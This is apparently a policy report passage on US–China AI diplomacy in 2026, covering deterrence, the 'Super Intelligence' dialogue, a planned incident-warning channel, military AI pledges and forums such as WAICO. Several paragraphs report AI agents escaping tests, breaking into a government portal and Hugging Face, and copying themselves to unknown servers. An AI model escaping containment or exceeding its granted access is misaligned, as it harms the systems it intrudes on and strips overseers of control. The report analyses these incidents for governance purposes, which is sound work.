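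One objection is that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this threat has to work before a project succeeds. Hunter Ash, quoted in the same forum post, argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that in the safety campaigners' own view, building superintelligence and using it are the same act. A government would therefore have to strike based on a forecast, and it might strike too late or hit a project that was no threat. Ordinary AI development has no obvious point at which it becomes a bid for dominance, and the Chinese government might already see American companies' current spending as one.

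Sabotage may also only delay a project, because a developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and its researchers would still have their knowledge after a cyberattack. Physical attacks would cause longer delays but are far more dangerous. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas, for example, would start a war between nuclear powers. If neither government believes the other would launch such an attack, the threat of one will not deter them.

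Deterrence could also undermine the alternatives to it. A company that expected an attack would spread out, bury or hide its data centres. That would make them harder for foreign agents to damage, but also harder for inspectors to check.

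## US–China talks and the competing forums for global rules

In 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. They have not agreed to inspect each other's data centres or to limit what their companies train. Most other governments discuss AI in larger forums, where the two countries disagree about whether the world should have common rules.

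### The record before 2026

At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to cooperate on research and to keep meeting, but accepted no binding obligations.

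In November 2023 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi had more success on a narrower subject when they affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either country, since neither was known to want AI to control its nuclear weapons, and it included no means of verification. But both governments published it in nearly the same words, which makes it a useful standard for judging later claims.

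### Three summits in six months

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai says the meeting moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, but specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

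The talks began in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American one. *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), a Xinhua report, mentions AI in one sentence at the end of its account of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already discussed AI outside that mechanism, at the Geneva meeting two years earlier.

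Diplomats and national security officials ran the Geneva talks, whereas tariff negotiators run the new ones. AI is less likely to be forgotten this way, because He and Bessent meet often and report to leaders who want trade deals. But either government could withhold cooperation on AI safety to gain something on soybeans or chips. The agenda already mixed safety and trade. Asia Times (2026) expected the September summit to cover both the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property, which is largely a commercial dispute.

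Neither government had seemed eager for restraint earlier that month. Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But at his meeting with Trump on 24 September, Xi said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

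The visit ended with an agreement to set up the dialogue and the incident channel. CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

The two leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. Washington had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies three days before the meeting, but the leaders still discussed AI.

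### What each government published

The two governments issued separate accounts of the September summit. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of the eight. The last row of the table concerns Shenzhen.

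| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to "SI" | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
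| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |
| People in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not in Xinhua's account of the meeting |

The two governments' sentences on the dialogue and the channel match so closely that negotiators almost certainly agreed on one text and each government then inserted its own term for AI.

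The White House's claim that Xi accepted the new name is harder to believe. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting uses 超级智能 ("super intelligence") for Trump's remarks on cooperation and the ordinary 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") for Xi's remarks on risk. Xinhua was treating the term as Trump's own. Xi may have agreed only that the Americans could use it.

Small differences like these are probably deliberate, since the two governments negotiate over single words. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, the American text had "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same three words as the Chinese text. Chinese diplomats commonly use "respect" to mean, among other things, that other countries should not challenge China's political system or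 its claim to Taiwan.

A claim that only one government makes isn't necessarily false. The White House also announced that China plans to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, which the Chinese list leaves out. Each government emphasises what its own public will like. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found the same pattern in May, when Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine, and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". This ambiguity helps keep the two governments on good terms, but it would be a serious problem in an agreement that someone had to enforce.

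### People in military decisions

Bessent gave two different descriptions of the military agreement in one television interview. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

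The two versions would have very different effects. A ship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so its crew can let the defence system fire by itself. A rule about "any military decisions" could forbid this, but a rule about launching major operations would not. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves each target or that a general approved the whole plan a week earlier.

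Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. It quotes Xi as saying only that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, which is close to what he said in July. Xinhua also reports that the leaders discussed other issues of common concern, so they could have reached an understanding that China chose not to publish. The evidence for this agreement is weaker than for the 2024 nuclear agreement, which both governments confirmed.

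At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on its responsible use, but the United States and China also did not. They may have changed their minds within nine months, particularly after the summer's incidents with escaped agents. A statement to that effect would be more convincing if the Chinese defence ministry repeated it.

Even a confirmed promise would be hard to check, because the relevant software runs inside each country's command systems. A memorandum on crisis communication and prevention would be less ambitious but may do more to prevent an accidental war. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude one as soon as possible. It would help officers explain an incident whether or not AI had caused it.

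### How the incident channel would work

Bessent gave the fullest description of the incident channel on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The channel would let each government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The separate dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight. The governments also plan to exchange best practices for testing models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

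A warning is useful mainly because it can prevent a mistake about who is responsible. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an attack from American computers and might reasonably conclude that the US government was behind it. Telling them within the hour that the agents had escaped, and how to block them, could prevent retaliation and help the engineers defend themselves. Similar incidents have already happened. In June an OpenAI agent got unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and in July the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

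For this to work, the company must notice the escape and tell its government. An official must then decide that the escape is serious enough to report, and send a message to someone who is available and has the authority to act. That person must believe the message. The governments have not publicly explained how any of these steps would happen.

In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Almost two months later, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

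The threshold is probably the hardest of these to settle. If it is too low, officials will get messages every time an agent misbehaves and will stop reading them carefully, but if it is too high, the warning will come only after the damage is obvious. A rule based on harm to the other country would cover the imagined attack on the power company, but not an agent that copied itself to an unknown server and might turn up anywhere. A rule based on what the model did would cover both, but would require governments to reveal embarrassing failures that had harmed nobody.

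China's emergency guidelines already provide a rough scale, with four levels of severity for AI incidents. The United States has no comparable federal scale and no general federal requirement that AI developers report such incidents. California requires the largest developers to report serious incidents, but to the state rather than the federal government. The White House could therefore learn of an AI system's escape from the news, at about the same time as the Chinese government.

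In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a Chinese agenda for filling these gaps. Citing people involved in the negotiations, it reported that there was too little time in September to settle details and that both countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The account wants the governments to agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviour is a serious loss of control. It then wants them to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one side fails to report. This is more demanding than anything Bessent has described, although an article on a state-linked account does not commit Chinese negotiators.

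The nuclear industry has a more complete arrangement. After Chernobyl in 1986, governments agreed to a convention under which a country must notify others of an accident if radioactive material may cross its borders. The notice must include details such as the time, place and likely cause, and each country names a contact point that is always available. But radiation detectors in other countries can expose a government that stays silent, whereas an AI incident leaves no comparable evidence unless the agents attack someone who notices.

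The channel, which some people compare to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials have often suspended contact when relations were bad, which is when a warning about AI would be most useful.

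Each government also has reasons to keep quiet about an escape. A full report would reveal what a model can do and how its safeguards failed, and the other country could use both to catch up or to attack. The negotiators could reduce this problem by limiting the first message to what the recipient needs to defend itself, such as the addresses the agents are using. The reporting government could explain the cause later or not at all.

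### Whether the November session took place

It is unclear whether the promised November session happened. 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported in September, citing Bessent, that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss the incident channel and AI risks, including out-of-control agents. On 17 November the talks were still pending. Trump and Xi met two days later and discussed AI, but Bessent did not mention a separate session, a staffed channel or an agreed threshold in his reported remarks afterwards.

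Whether the leaders kept their promise may depend on what counts as an "exchange". The Korea Times thought the White House's wording probably referred to the meeting between Trump and Xi, in which case they kept it by talking about AI in Shenzhen. If the promise was for officials to negotiate the details, there is no public evidence that they have done so.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. AsiaOne expects them to deal with the planned tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce, and reports no plans to discuss AI. They could still raise it, and the action plan agreed in Shenzhen could naturally include rules for the incident channel. So far the two governments have only agreed to set up the channel. Whether it works will depend on the officials involved, and the governments may not yet have exchanged those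 officials' names and telephone numbers.

### The wider forums

Two governments can warn each other about incidents on their own, but companies in other countries also build AI, and a catastrophe would harm people everywhere. 玉渊谭天 lists bringing more countries into the discussion as its third aim. It also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested California could try out cooperation with China while Washington moves slowly. US states can sign non-binding arrangements with foreign governments, as California has done with China on climate, but they cannot make treaties.

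Several international bodies already exist. None of those in the table can inspect a company, stop a model or punish a government.

| Forum | Members | Role | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, since 2023 | Governments, companies and researchers invited by the host | Discussion | Non-binding declarations and company pledges |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Reviewing evidence | A yearly report |
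| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | Discussion | A summary of the meeting |
| Network of safety institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Developing methods for testing models | Joint tests and technical guidance |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Governments that join, on China's initiative | Cooperation on technology, training and standards | Little so far, since it dates from July 2026 |

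The summits have grown larger and focused less on catastrophic risk. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, but China, which attended, did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI with little in it about catastrophic risk, while the United States and Britain refused. Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration at the New Delhi summit a year later, which was easier to accept because cooperation under it was only voluntary. The summits' most useful result for safety is probably the promises companies made in Seoul, although many of the companies were slow to keep them.

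The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel is supposed to assess evidence without recommending policies, somewhat like the panel that reviews climate science. No more than two of its members may have the same nationality. The Dialogue is for governments, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. An agreed account of the evidence could help governments that disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. But a yearly report may soon be out of date, because the leading companies release new models every few weeks.

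The network of safety institutes has the most technical expertise. It began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Its members have jointly tested the same models to find out why their results differ, for instance across languages. Any serious agreement would need this work, since two governments cannot enforce a limit on dangerous abilities if their tests produce different results. China's absence is therefore a weakness. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could partly make up for it, if the experts at CAISI and their Chinese counterparts take part.

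The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it would do little about superintelligence. It requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and it exempts activities that protect national security. Governments began signing it in September 2024. The Biden administration, Britain and the EU signed it, but China has not.

### Xi's global framework and Trump's objection

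Xi has called for governments to agree by consensus on a global framework for AI. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, even as he and Xi agreed to work more closely together.

Trump's administration had already taken this position in September 2025, when his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats considered the panel an overreach by the UN, although the panel has no power to tell anyone what to do.

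The administration is willing to cooperate on AI when it chooses the partner and the subject. It has agreed to an incident channel with China, belongs to the network of safety institutes and signed the New Delhi declaration. It rejects any body in which other countries could outvote it on rules for an industry that American companies lead. This position is coherent, and similar reasoning has kept the United States out of other international institutions. But if incidents can spread from any country, a deal with China alone does not cover the other countries where someone might run a dangerous model, including one downloaded from a Chinese or American company.

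A consensus rule should address the fear of being outvoted, because every member would have a veto, but the United States could still object to the wording of a framework. One that repeated Xi's complaint about "overstretching" national security would not bind Washington, but China could cite it in arguments about export licences. American negotiators have good reason to refuse such wording, which is a reason to take part and negotiate over the text rather than stay away.

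Requiring consensus is also likely to produce weak safety rules, since countries that expect great benefits from AI and see little danger can block anything stronger. China would have a veto too, so Xi's proposal would commit Beijing to very little, at least at first, and is a much smaller concession than it may sound.

China's support for common rules has also been selective. It backs the UN and has proposed WAICO, but it did not sign the statement on risk thresholds in Seoul or the declaration on military AI in Spain. This may be partly because Western governments had a large role in drafting those texts, and partly because both dealt with specific duties, whereas China's own proposals mostly concern development and equal access. In a September speech to the UN, Vice-President Han Zheng asked countries to take "a people-centered approach" to AI, which hardly any government would oppose.

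The two leaders differ mostly over who should write the rules. Neither has offered to let an international body limit what his country's companies build.

### Whose interests WAICO serves

China proposed WAICO in July 2025 and launched it in Shanghai a year later. China proposed that the organisation help countries share technology, close the gap between rich and poor in access to AI, and bring their rules and technical standards closer together. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the launch conference.

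Critics see this as a way to extend Chinese influence. The host country of an international body usually has an advantage, since its officials are nearby and its citizens often fill many of the jobs. A ministry in Africa or Central Asia that trains its staff on Chinese models and writes its rules to match Chinese standards will probably keep buying from Chinese companies. Some of the support for the critics' view comes from China itself. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and they pointed to the 28 partnerships as the reason. This suggests that they see the partnerships partly as a way to compete with the United States, and not only as help for poorer countries.

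The argument that WAICO gives poorer countries a voice rests on how little say they have elsewhere. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Japan and six rich Western countries had taken part in all seven. Kenya is the only African member among the ten founders of the safety institutes' network. For a government outside these groups, an invitation to Shanghai may be the only one it has received. It may also care more about getting any useful AI than about superintelligence, and Chinese open-weight models are free to download.

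These two views are compatible. China can gain influence because it offers something poorer countries want and others have not provided. The United States also hopes to gain from exporting its AI, as the 2025 Action Plan states, but it mostly offers products and bilateral deals rather than a seat in an organisation. A seat has some value even in a body that China dominates, since members can meet there and coordinate their demands.

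How much say members get in WAICO depends on its rules on who pays for the organisation, who appoints its staff, and whether members can adopt a position that China opposes. It also depends on access to technology, because Beijing's draft export controls from October would let officials restrict some of the know-how that WAICO promises to share. A member that quarrelled with China might find its access less secure than expected.

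The organisation's membership limits what it can do for safety. Most of its likely members do not train frontier models, so a promise by them not to build superintelligence would require no sacrifice and prevent very little. They could still help in smaller ways, by reporting incidents, refusing to host undeclared data centres or asking Chinese developers to publish their test results. Chinese companies have been slow to publish such results at home, and a request from dozens of foreign customers might have more effect than another Western open letter.
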